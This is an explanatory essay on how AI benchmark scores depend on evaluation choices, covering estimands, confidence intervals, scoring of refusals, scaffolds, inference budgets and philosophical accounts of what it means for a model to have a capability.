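# What AI capability scores measure when tools, fine-tuning and refusals change the result

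## The choices behind a benchmark score

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. AI developers, government institutes and independent testing companies run models on benchmarks to find out what the models can do, and they usually report the result as a single percentage. Buyers use these percentages to choose between products, while regulators and safety teams use them to judge whether a model could, for instance, help a novice break into a computer network.

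A benchmark score depends on the test and the procedure as well as the model. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes it as an observation that the three produce together at a particular time. Changing the procedure can change the score substantially. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, when a weaker model answered the questions that Fable's safeguards blocked. It scored 55.56% when every blocked question counted as a failure.

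### The parts of an evaluation

Strictly speaking, a model is its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. A developer may add safeguards around the weights, such as a safeguard classifier, which is a separate filter that screens requests and answers and can block them. Many models also learn during training to decline certain requests. That behavior is stored in the weights, so switching off the filter does not remove it.

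For tasks longer than a quiz question, evaluators add a scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools (such as a web browser or a place to run code), manages its memory and runs it step by step. An inference budget limits the time, money, attempts or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that the model may use on a task. Evaluators also choose the tasks and a scoring rule, which might compare each answer with a key, run tests on the code or have another model grade the answer. They also need a rule for runs that do not finish normally because the model refused, the software crashed, time ran out or the model broke the rules of the task.

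The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, publishes guidance for outside testers. *Best Practice* (2026) uses the term "evaluation protocol" for the full set of procedures. It recommends that testers record which company hosted the model, how much reasoning effort they allowed, and whether the safeguards were on or off and why. It also recommends one scoring rule for all models. However, an evaluator who wants each model's best performance may have to use different prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do.

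Even the company that hosts a model can affect its score. In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) ran the same model weights on two hosting services, using the same 128 office tasks, and got 26.12 on one and 62.25 on the other. A later check found that the lower-scoring service rejected requests with more than four images, though the test's specification called for up to thirteen, and that the other service cut answers off at 32,768 tokens despite advertising 262,144. They ran the tasks only once on each service, so chance may account for some of the gap.

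Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, concludes that a score describes a whole configuration. To assess the model alone, an evaluator would need to test each model in several scaffolds and several models in each scaffold. Stenstrom and colleagues go further, arguing that no model-only score is available when a developer keeps the weights private, because outsiders cannot control how the service runs them.

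### Estimand, estimator and estimate

Statisticians have separate terms for the quantity they want to know, the method they use to estimate it, and the number they get. Suppose a commuter wants to know how long it takes to get to work by bus, and times ten trips. Nine take 30 minutes, and one takes 90 because the bus breaks down. The average is 36 minutes with the breakdown included and 30 without it.

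Both calculations are correct, but they estimate different quantities. Thirty-six minutes is an estimate of how long the journey takes when the commuter sets out by bus, whether or not the bus breaks down, and thirty minutes is an estimate of how long it takes when the bus works. Each of these quantities is an estimand. The method (time ten trips, then average them with or without breakdowns) is the estimator, and the resulting number is the estimate. Timing another hundred trips would bring the estimate closer to its estimand, but whether to include breakdowns would still depend on what the commuter wants the number for.

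Fixing the estimand early also guards against choosing a definition for the result it gives. Someone who favors the bus company and has seen the data will prefer 30. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore defines an estimand as something researchers specify before they collect data. It warns that researchers who leave the estimand open can switch definitions after seeing the results, which raises the risk of false positives.

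It is sometimes hard to tell whether a change in method has altered the estimate or the estimand, the quantity being estimated. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) distinguishes them by how the population is defined. A different sample changes only the estimate if the researcher named an outside population beforehand, but if the sample defines the population, changing its weights changes the estimand. It is often unclear which case applies to an AI benchmark.

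The estimand is usually a proxy for something vaguer, such as "reasoning ability". Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. Concluding that the model reasons well requires more assumptions than expecting a similar result on more questions of the same kind, and it depends partly on what one thinks a capability is.

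### The score as an expected value

A little notation makes the choices visible. Write $w$ for the weights, $g$ for the safeguards around them and $h$ for the scaffold, tools and hosting service. Together they form the system, $S = (w, g, h)$. The conditions are $C = (b, r, u)$, where $b$ is the inference budget, $r$ the scoring rule and $u$ the rule for runs that do not finish normally. $D$ stands for the collection of tasks, including how much weight each task carries. The estimand is then

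$$\theta(S, C, D) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[\, Y(t, \varepsilon;\, S, C)\, \right]$$

In the formula, $Y$ is the mark for one run of the system on a task $t$, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second run on the same task can end differently. The symbol $\varepsilon$ stands for all the randomness within a run, and $\mathbb{E}$ means expected value, the average over endless repetitions. Averaging over $\varepsilon$ gives $p(t)$, the system's probability of success on task $t$. Averaging $p(t)$ over the tasks in $D$ gives $\theta$.

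Nobody can repeat a run endlessly. The usual estimator takes $n$ tasks, runs each one $K$ times and averages the marks:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{nK} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K} Y_{ik}$$

*GPQA Diamond*, Liquid AI's description of its own testing setup, specifies 198 questions and five attempts at each, for 990 answers per model.

The rule $u$ sets the mark for each run, but it can also change what the score measures. Say a system attempts 100 tasks once each, gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and refuses 10. If $u$ gives a refusal zero, the score is 80%. If $u$ drops refusals, the score is 80 out of 90, or 88.9%. Dropping them changes the formula, because the expected value now covers only runs that ended normally, on tasks that the system's refusals helped to select. If a second model attempts the 10 refused tasks and gets 6 right, the score is 86%, but $S$ now includes that second model.

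The budget and the scoring rule can change what a score measures just as much. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, Huang found that counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points over the single-attempt figure. The increase came from measuring the probability of at least one success in four attempts instead of the probability of success in one, not from any improvement in the systems.

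### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Evaluators often leave $D$ unstated. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this in February 2026 with report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes two estimands that evaluators commonly call "accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in the benchmark, so $D$ contains only those $n$ questions, each with weight $1/n$. Generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to them. The same average can estimate both, so a reader who sees only "71%" cannot tell which one the evaluator meant.

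Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy differ in their uncertainty, though. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study, and its width depends on what would vary between repetitions. Only the model's answers would vary for benchmark accuracy, while the questions would also vary for generalized accuracy, since the evaluator might have ended up with an easier or harder batch.

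Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had already set out the arithmetic by treating a benchmark's questions as random draws from a larger, unseen "super-population". Let $V_q$ be the variance of $p(t)$ between questions, and $V_r$ the average variance between runs on the same question. The variance of the estimate is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_q + \frac{V_r}{K}\right) \text{ for generalized accuracy, and } \frac{V_r}{nK} \text{ for benchmark accuracy.}$$

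More runs per question shrink $V_r/K$ and leave $V_q$ alone. Miller works with a simple case in which success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that $V_q = 1/12$ and $V_r = 1/6$. For a benchmark of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, those values give these 95% margins:

| Runs per question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.7 points | ±7.0 points |
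| 5 | ±2.5 points | ±4.8 points |
| Very many | close to 0 | ±4.0 points |

With enough runs, an evaluator can measure a system's accuracy on these 198 questions almost exactly, but the estimate of its accuracy on questions of that kind stays uncertain by four points either way until the benchmark has more questions.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on GPQA Diamond and two other benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. In the GPQA Diamond results presented in NIST's summary, *New Report*, the different methods gave similar accuracy figures but intervals of quite different widths. The common shortcut, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by $\sqrt{n}$, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.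 For those pairs, an evaluator could say with confidence that one model beat the other on this test, but could not be as confident that it would win on a new test of the same kind.

The report also recommends the generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates a difficulty for each question and treats those difficulties as random draws. This model narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy further, but it requires more assumptions. It also separates the variance between runs of the same question from the variance between questions. The models averaged roughly 83% both on "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. On the penguin questions, their results varied less between runs and more between questions. Repeated runs would therefore improve the precision of an estimate more on "Formal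 Fallacies", while extra questions would improve the precision of generalized accuracy more on "Penguins in a Table".

NIST leaves the choice of estimand to the evaluator's purpose. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, thinks accuracy on the fixed set is enough only when those particular questions matter, as with a driving test whose questions are public or a list of famous open problems in mathematics. For most benchmarks, people care about the ability behind the answers, and Wang holds that the uncertainty should then include the chance involved in which questions were drawn. That seems right, but generalized accuracy is less firmly defined than its formula suggests, because it depends on what counts as a "similar" question, and benchmark authors rarely pick questions at random from any list. Stenstrom and colleagues are unusually frank about this. They report their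 scores without a standard error, as a complete count over a fixed set, and use intervals only to assess whether a ranking would hold on another set built by their own procedure. They do not claim that the intervals cover office work in general.

Generalizing from the fixed questions to the wider population also requires assumptions that can fail. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the assumption that the test data are independent of the model. A model that had memorized all 198 questions would truly have a high benchmark accuracy, but its generalized accuracy could be almost anything. Questions may also come in related groups. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and when Miller accounted for this grouping on real data, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites work by Bowyer and colleagues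 showing that the standard confidence intervals become unreliable for benchmarks with a few hundred questions or fewer, which include GPQA Diamond.

$D$ can change even when every question stays the same. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from multiple software projects, and weighting each project equally, instead of each task, changes the estimand. Huang compared the top ten entries pair by pair under that kind of reweighting, treating two points as the smallest difference worth reporting. Five of the 45 pairs had a stable winner, and in 39 the difference was too small or too uncertain to call.

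### What the interval leaves out

The NIST analysis covers only $t$ and $\varepsilon$, the chance variation from the questions and from the run. It takes $S$ and $C$ as given, so an interval doesn't show how the score would change under other choices of either. Vals AI ran the GPQA Diamond test, and its results page, *Claude Fable 5* (2026), gives a margin of 1.94 points for the 93.18% score. The score with refusals counted as failures is more than 37 points lower.

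Anyone reading a capability score has several questions to ask. Which tools did the model have, and were they better than the ones its users get? How much elicitation did the evaluators do, meaning how hard did they work on prompts, scaffolds and extra computation to bring out the model's best performance? A quick trial with default settings and a month of expert tuning can both produce a percentage on the same benchmark. Did they test the version on sale, a helpful-only variant that refuses little or nothing, or a copy they had trained further? When a run ended in a refusal, a crash, a timeout or cheating, did they mark it wrong, run it again, leave it out or let another model answer?

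## What it means for a model to have a capability

The expected value $\theta(S, C, D)$ is how often a system succeeds under stated conditions. People who read benchmark scores usually want to know what the model can do more broadly, including under conditions nobody tested. A regulator who learns that a chatbot declined every question about malware will still ask whether the weights could produce working malware.

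There are three main accounts of what it means to say a model "can" do something. On the conditional account, a model can do whatever it would reliably succeed at if it tried. On the latent-trait account, capability is a hidden quantity that evaluators infer from the pattern of right and wrong answers. On the operational account, a score describes the configuration that produced it, and an evaluator cannot check any claim about capability beyond that.

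### Competence, performance and packed glasses

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the ability a person or system has, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Kevin makes mistakes in poor light or when distracted, but he still has the ability. They think AI evaluators often miss this distinction. A new prompt or sampling method can raise a model's score without changing its weights, which is most naturally described as the evaluators getting better at bringing out an ability the model already had.

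*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) makes a similar point about grammar. Results differ depending on whether researchers ask a model if a sentence is grammatical or look at the probabilities it assigns to sentences, probably because the explicit question makes extra demands, much as limited memory or motor control can hide what an infant knows. High accuracy doesn't establish competence either, because shallow rules of thumb can produce it. Harding and Sharadin cite BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Three simple rules explained most of its success, including one that accepted any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its performance dropped on examples built to defeat those rules.

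Philosophers have run into the same problem with ordinary objects. It is tempting to define a fragile glass as one that would break if someone struck it. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* calls this the simple conditional analysis and rejects it, crediting the refutation to C. B. Martin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects the counterexamples:

- Packing material around a glass will stop it from breaking, yet the glass seems as fragile as before. The packing masks the disposition.
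- A "fink" changes the disposition at the moment of testing, like a device that makes a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it.
- A "mimicker" produces the response without the disposition. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it will break when struck if a bystander who hates the sound tears it apart.

All of these have rough parallels in AI. A safeguard classifier that blocks answers acts like packing around the weights. A service that detects a risky request and hands it to a weaker model resembles a fink, because testing changes what is being tested. A model's memorized answers mimic competence.

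### The conditional account

Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and weights, and treat everything else (the prompt, the sampling method, the scaffold) as background conditions. They first consider a simple definition, which they believe most practitioners hold, that a model can do something if there are background conditions in which it does so reliably. This definition is too broad because it counts correct answers that the prompt supplied. If a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model can answer correctly without doing any addition. An evaluator could write a prompt like that for every sum in a test, and the model would get a perfect score.

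Their own definition adds a condition. Fix a way of testing for some capability $\varphi$, meaning a supply of queries and a standard of success. Then:

A model is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which, reliably across the queries, it succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing the task.

They describe a model whose output meets the "if" clause as trying, without implying that it has wants or intentions. They propose a two-part test for this. The output should change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. For example, a model that is adding should give a new answer when the 23 in "what is 23 + 34?" becomes 24, but the same answer when the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?". The model that was told to say 57 fails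 the first part. A model that adds badly still counts as trying.

In practice, the evaluator runs many queries under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that fail a test for trying chosen in advance, and checks how often the rest succeed. Let $A = 1$ when a run counts as an attempt. The quantity behind the definition is then roughly

$$\theta_{\text{cond}} = \max_{B}\; P(Y = 1 \mid A = 1;\; w, B)$$

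and the model has the capability if this is high enough to count as reliable. The formula helps to sort out what different interventions do. If only attempts can earn credit, the ordinary success rate is the probability of an attempt multiplied by the probability of success given an attempt. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt partly raise the first factor, by showing the model which task to do, while asking for step-by-step reasoning raises the second. Training a model on human preferences, which is one way to make it refuse harmful requests, mostly lowers the first and leaves the second alone.

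Philosophers have argued over conditional definitions of human ability for decades, and the best-known objection applies to models too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes Keith Lehrer's example of someone with a pathological aversion to red candy, perhaps because it looks like drops of blood. This person would succeed in taking a piece if they chose to, but they can't choose to, so it seems wrong to say that they are able to take one. Defining ability as a disposition to succeed when trying doesn't obviously help, since Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that this definition inherits some of the same problems.

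A model trained so thoroughly that no prompt could make it attempt hate speech would be like Lehrer's candy-hater. Harding and Sharadin accept that we would probably want to say the training had removed the ability, even if it remained true that the model would succeed if it tried. They point to an amendment by Mandelkern and colleagues, which says that an agent has an ability if some action is practically available to it and it would succeed if it tried that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry objects that "practically available" is itself a kind of ability, so the definition is circular. For language models, we can avoid the circularity by measuring availability as the probability that the model produces text that carries out the action. This seems to me the most useful part of the proposal, though somebody still has to decide how high that probability must be.

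Harding and Sharadin concede that the test for trying also has weaknesses. In a task such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so there is little to hold fixed. It is also unclear how much rewording is enough to rule out a memorized answer. They expect some cases to need evidence from inside the model, and they advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of queries.

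### The latent-trait account

A teacher who gives a reading test wants to know how well the students read, which nobody can observe directly. Measurement theorists call an attribute like this a construct. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models and treats a benchmark as a way of gathering evidence about constructs such as language understanding.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed a theory of capability, usually without stating it. Most evaluators assume classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century. It splits the mark on question $i$ into a true score and an error:

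$$Y_i = \theta_i + e_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}[e_i] = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_i, e_i) = 0$$

The errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the true score. Capability is the unweighted average of $\theta_i$ over the questions, so it is another name for the expected score $\theta$.

Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive exams, puts a separate ability parameter behind the answers. Call it $\eta$. In its one-dimensional form,

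$$P(Y_i = 1 \mid \eta) = \sigma(a_i \eta - b_i)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero. The number $b_i$ reflects the difficulty of the question. The number $a_i$ is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.

Two models with equal accuracy can get different values of $\eta$ because questions with high discrimination carry more information. Take a test of two questions, both with $b = 0$, where the first has $a = 2$ and the second $a = 0.5$. One model gets only the first right and another gets only the second right, so both score 50%. The best-fitting ability solves

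$$\sum_i a_i \left[\, Y_i - \sigma(a_i \eta - b_i) \,\right] = 0$$

which gives about $+0.86$ for the model that got the first question right and $-0.86$ for the other. If every question had the same discrimination, models with equal totals on the same test would get equal estimates, however difficult the questions were. Difficulty matters when models answer different questions, as they do in an adaptive test, because 60% on a hard set indicates more ability than 60% on an easy one.

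Jo and Wilson tried these theories on seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with one to seven billion parameters. They used eight tasks from two benchmarks, including spotting sarcasm and choosing the word that rhymes. For each question they drew 20 variants of the wording from a collection of about 150 per task, and compared average accuracy across the variants with accuracy on the original wording. The two differed by up to 15 percentage points, and which was higher depended on the model and the task. On a task about judging causes, the smaller of two Gemma models scored higher than the larger one with the original wording, but lower when they averaged over the variants.

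Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models the same way, but item response theory separated some models that accuracy could not, using fewer questions. One Qwen model was equally accurate on the sarcasm task and a word-category task, but its estimated ability was lower on sarcasm because the category questions were harder.

A larger disagreement came from theories that split ability into skills. In one of them, a cognitive diagnostic model, a movie-recommendation task required social reasoning, so poor results on it lowered the estimate of that skill. Another, a Bayesian network, included a skill for world knowledge, and many of the same failures counted against that skill instead. The Bayesian network therefore gave much higher estimates of social reasoning from the same answers. A finding that a model is weak at social reasoning depends partly on the evaluator's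 assumptions about which tasks need which skills.

The main difficulty for the latent-trait account is that psychologists built these theories for people, whose slips they could treat as random. A model's errors often depend systematically on the wording of the question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. Jo and Wilson therefore add terms for them:

$$Y_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + e_i$$

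Here $x_i$ is the wording, $h$ the settings and $c$ the context (this $h$ is narrower than the scaffold-and-hosting $h$ used earlier). More runs shrink the random error $e_i$ but don't change the other terms. Recovering $\theta_i$ requires assuming that the effect of wording averages to zero over all natural phrasings, and then sampling from those phrasings. Nobody knows the distribution of natural phrasings, and a typical benchmark has a single phrasing per question, often from the same few writers.

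The rewording experiment shows that the problem is real for small models. A preliminary check suggests that it also affects larger ones, since GPT-4.1 and its smaller version showed gaps of roughly 0 to 8 points on movie recommendations and somewhat larger gaps on GPQA. But two older models on two tasks are weak evidence about current models. Jo and Wilson also set the ability scale by assuming that abilities across the pool of models have mean zero and variance one, so an ability of 1 means little without knowing which other models were in the pool.

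Some engineers would reply that a benchmark is a tool for quick comparison and needs no theory of ability. Jo and Wilson answer that even a rough comparison involves deciding which variation to ignore, and that stating this decision need not slow anyone down. Others care only whether a score predicts failures or user satisfaction after release. Jo and Wilson accept that such outcomes may be the final test, but think an explicit theory helps identify what the score predicts. Their argument is persuasive when people use a score to make claims about scientific progress. It is less persuasive for a company choosing between two customer-service systems, which could test both on its own customers' questions.

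### The operational account

An operationalist would tell that company to do just that. On this account there are only success rates of particular systems under particular conditions, and no hidden ability to recover. Others can check the claim "this system solved 71% of these tasks with these tools and this budget", and it remains true whichever theory of ability is right.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports 296 measurements of 205 models because it lists the same model separately with reasoning mode on and off. All runs had tools disabled. For externally hosted models, the researchers also recorded the date and settings of each run, since a company can change what it serves under the same name.

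The philosopher Rudolf Carnap took a similar line on dispositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed that if something is put into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. Carnap accepted that this leaves open whether a sugar cube that never gets wet is soluble. Later philosophers handled the packed glass by specifying the conditions more precisely. The glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, but not when struck in it. On this view, there is no further fact about whether the glass is "really" fragile. An operationalist can say the same about a model behind a filter.

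The cost is that a strict operationalist has no grounds for predicting anything outside the tested configuration. Change one word of the prompt and, strictly, there is a new quantity to measure. One remedy is to define capability over a range of conditions instead of a single one. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) groups similar test items into "capability slices" and defines capability as a consistent pattern of behavior over one or more of them, so that a single failure, which might come from an ambiguous question or a parsing error, doesn't count as a missing capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses an average over both queries $q$ and prompts $p$:

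$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[\, m(q, p) \,\right] \geq \tau$$

where $m$ measures performance and $\tau$ is a baseline. The capability is present if the average stays significantly above the baseline and survives small changes of wording. This makes the claim sturdier, but someone still has to choose $Q$ and $\mathcal{P}$, and a model can fail on the chosen prompts while succeeding on others.

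The operational account is also hard to reconcile with the intuition that two copies of the same weights have the same capabilities, even if only one is behind a filter. Similarly, two identical glasses seem equally fragile even if only one is in protective packaging, because fragility seems to depend on what the glass is made of. This matters in practice because a thief who copied the weights would leave the filter behind. An operationalist can reply that the theft creates a new configuration, which anyone worried about theft should test, and this reply is sound as long as someone can run the test.

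### A model that refuses

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions about network security. It refuses 60, attempts 40 and gets 36 right. If refusals count as failures, the score is 36%, which is the right figure for measuring how much help the model gives its users.

On the conditional account, the relevant figure is 36 out of 40, or 90%, but this covers only the questions the model attempted. Had it attempted all 100, its score could have been anywhere from 36% to 96%, and that hypothetical score may not have a definite value. The source of the refusals also matters. If a filter produced them, the case resembles the packed glass, and Harding and Sharadin would say that the model keeps its general ability but lacks the ability in that deployment. If training produced them, the obstacle is in the weights, which is closer to the aversion to red candy.

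Under the latent-trait account, evaluators have to decide how to score refusals before they can estimate a model's ability, $\eta$. Counting refusals as errors lowers the estimate. If many models in the pool refuse the same questions, it also makes those questions look harder than they are. Leaving refusals out avoids both effects, but it assumes that models that refuse a question would have done as well on it as equally able models that answer.

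### A model that succeeds one time in ten

Two different models can both score 10%. One has a 10% chance of solving each task, and the other always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. Given ten attempts at each task and a reliable way to recognize a correct answer, the first would solve about 65% of the tasks ($1 - 0.9^{10}$), and the second would still solve 10%. Finding out what a model can do therefore requires its success rates on individual tasks as well as the average.

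For the first kind of model, the conditional account depends on what counts as "reliably". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related view by Romy Jaster, on which an agent has an ability if it succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which it intends to. How high is sufficient depends on the purpose. A surgeon who succeeds at an operation one time in ten is not able to do it in the sense that matters to a patient. For a harmful capability, Harding and Sharadin note that even a single success might be cause for concern. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can easily retry.

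Item response theory doesn't need a cutoff, because it treats ability as a matter of degree. A 10% chance of success means that $a_i\eta - b_i$ is about $-2.2$, so the task is hard for this model. The simple formula doesn't account for lucky guesses, which matter on multiple-choice tests. With four options, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, so 10% would be worse than chance. But if the answer is a six-digit number, one correct answer in ten tries is very unlikely to be luck. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds, one near zero for tasks that are effectively impossible and a higher one for tasks the model can solve reliably, and treats the tasks in between as the frontier of what the model is learning. It lets researchers set the higher threshold anywhere up to 100%, so whether a 10% success rate counts as reliable depends on their choice.

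### A model that needs a calculator

A model might multiply six-digit numbers correctly 5% of the time alone and 98% of the time with a calculator. An operationalist reports both scores and makes no further claim about the model's ability.

If the calculator counts as a background condition, the conditional account implies that the model can multiply, because the model reliably succeeds under that condition. The test for trying doesn't block this conclusion, since the output changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. Harding and Sharadin have a partial answer. They regard the boundary of a model as largely conventional, allow evaluators to count as part of the model whatever stays fixed across all its evaluations, and suggest treating especially complex scaffolding as creating a new model. But a calculator is not complex, so the account needs a list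 of permitted background conditions to settle whether the model can multiply.

Philosophers' distinctions between kinds of ability help explain why intuitions conflict. A trained tennis player without a racquet has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, because there is nothing to serve with. A model without its calculator differs from the player because the calculator does the multiplication, whereas a racquet doesn't serve by itself. The distinction between narrow and wide abilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Kadri Vihvelin, fits the model better. A narrow ability depends only on what is inside the agent, while a wide one also depends on the agent's surroundings. The model's ability to multiply is wide and belongs to the model and the calculator together.

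On the latent-trait account, giving a model a calculator changes the questions as much as it changes the model. Multiplying six-digit numbers is no longer harder than multiplying two-digit ones, so difficulties estimated without calculators no longer apply. This can be an advantage with word problems, which require setting up the calculation as well as doing it. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) distinguishes natural capability, the success rate when the model gets no help, from intrinsic capability, the success rate when the evaluator supplies correct answers to the preceding steps. A model might solve 40% of word problems alone and 90% with the arithmetic done for it. The 90% is the better estimate of how well the model sets up the problem, though it would be misleading as a measure of arithmetic.

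## Tools, scaffolds and inference budgets

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, lists the 100% in its results table, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes its figure of 70.3%. Each score measures the model and its scaffold together, just as a multiplication score would measure a model and its calculator together. The weights have no score of their own because they can't play a game without software to show them the board and pass on their moves.

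### The two ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives fuller results for an earlier model, which OpenAI released in September. The standard scaffold is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, and it carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other scaffold, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts:

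| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the standard scaffold but less than one point with the adapter. The model scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning than it did in the standard scaffold at maximum effort. Maximum effort also cost the least in both setups, presumably because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves to finish it.

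OpenAI had already looked into the reasons with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

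Comparing scores from different scaffolds can exaggerate progress between models. In ARC Prize's results table, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% with the standard scaffold and GPT-6 scored 99.95% with the adapter, a rise of 92 points in two months. GPT-6 Astra's best score with the standard scaffold was 62.7%, a rise of about 55 points.

Extra tools can also make a comparison with people unfair. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, which let it run code. The model wrote its own maze solvers, planners and search programs. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

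### Scores as curves

With everything else fixed, the expected score is a function $\theta(h, b)$ of the scaffold $h$ and the inference budget $b$. A single published percentage is one value of that function, and the table above gives twelve. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each reasoning model as a line of connected points, one per effort level.

A curve of score against budget lets readers compare models at the same budget and see whether the score was still rising at the largest one. If it was, the highest measured score understates what the model could do with a larger budget. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models on long software tasks, describes a simpler precaution in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. After its runs, it checks whether the model had enough tokens.

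The number of tokens a model needs depends on the tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of programming agents, models wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens in their median failed run as in their median solved run with the same scaffold. A moderate cap there would probably stop more failures than successes. By contrast, *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, solved tasks took more calls to the model than failed ones in 17 of 20 configurations. A tight cap there would be more likely to cut off successes.

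Comparisons also depend on the unit used to set the budget. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a Robocurve experiment in which OpenAI's Astra directed robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, at an average cost of $164.34. Modified controls let it send several commands without waiting for another model response, and it succeeded in all 10, at $12.72 each. Both setups had the same allowance of model calls, but a budget in dollars would have given a very different comparison. Li and colleagues warn that the label "high reasoning effort" may also mean different amounts of thinking in different scaffolds.

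### How much a change of scaffold matters

Published scaffold effects are often large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5's scores on SWE-bench Pro, which were 45.9% in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. But many such comparisons use only one run per scaffold, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

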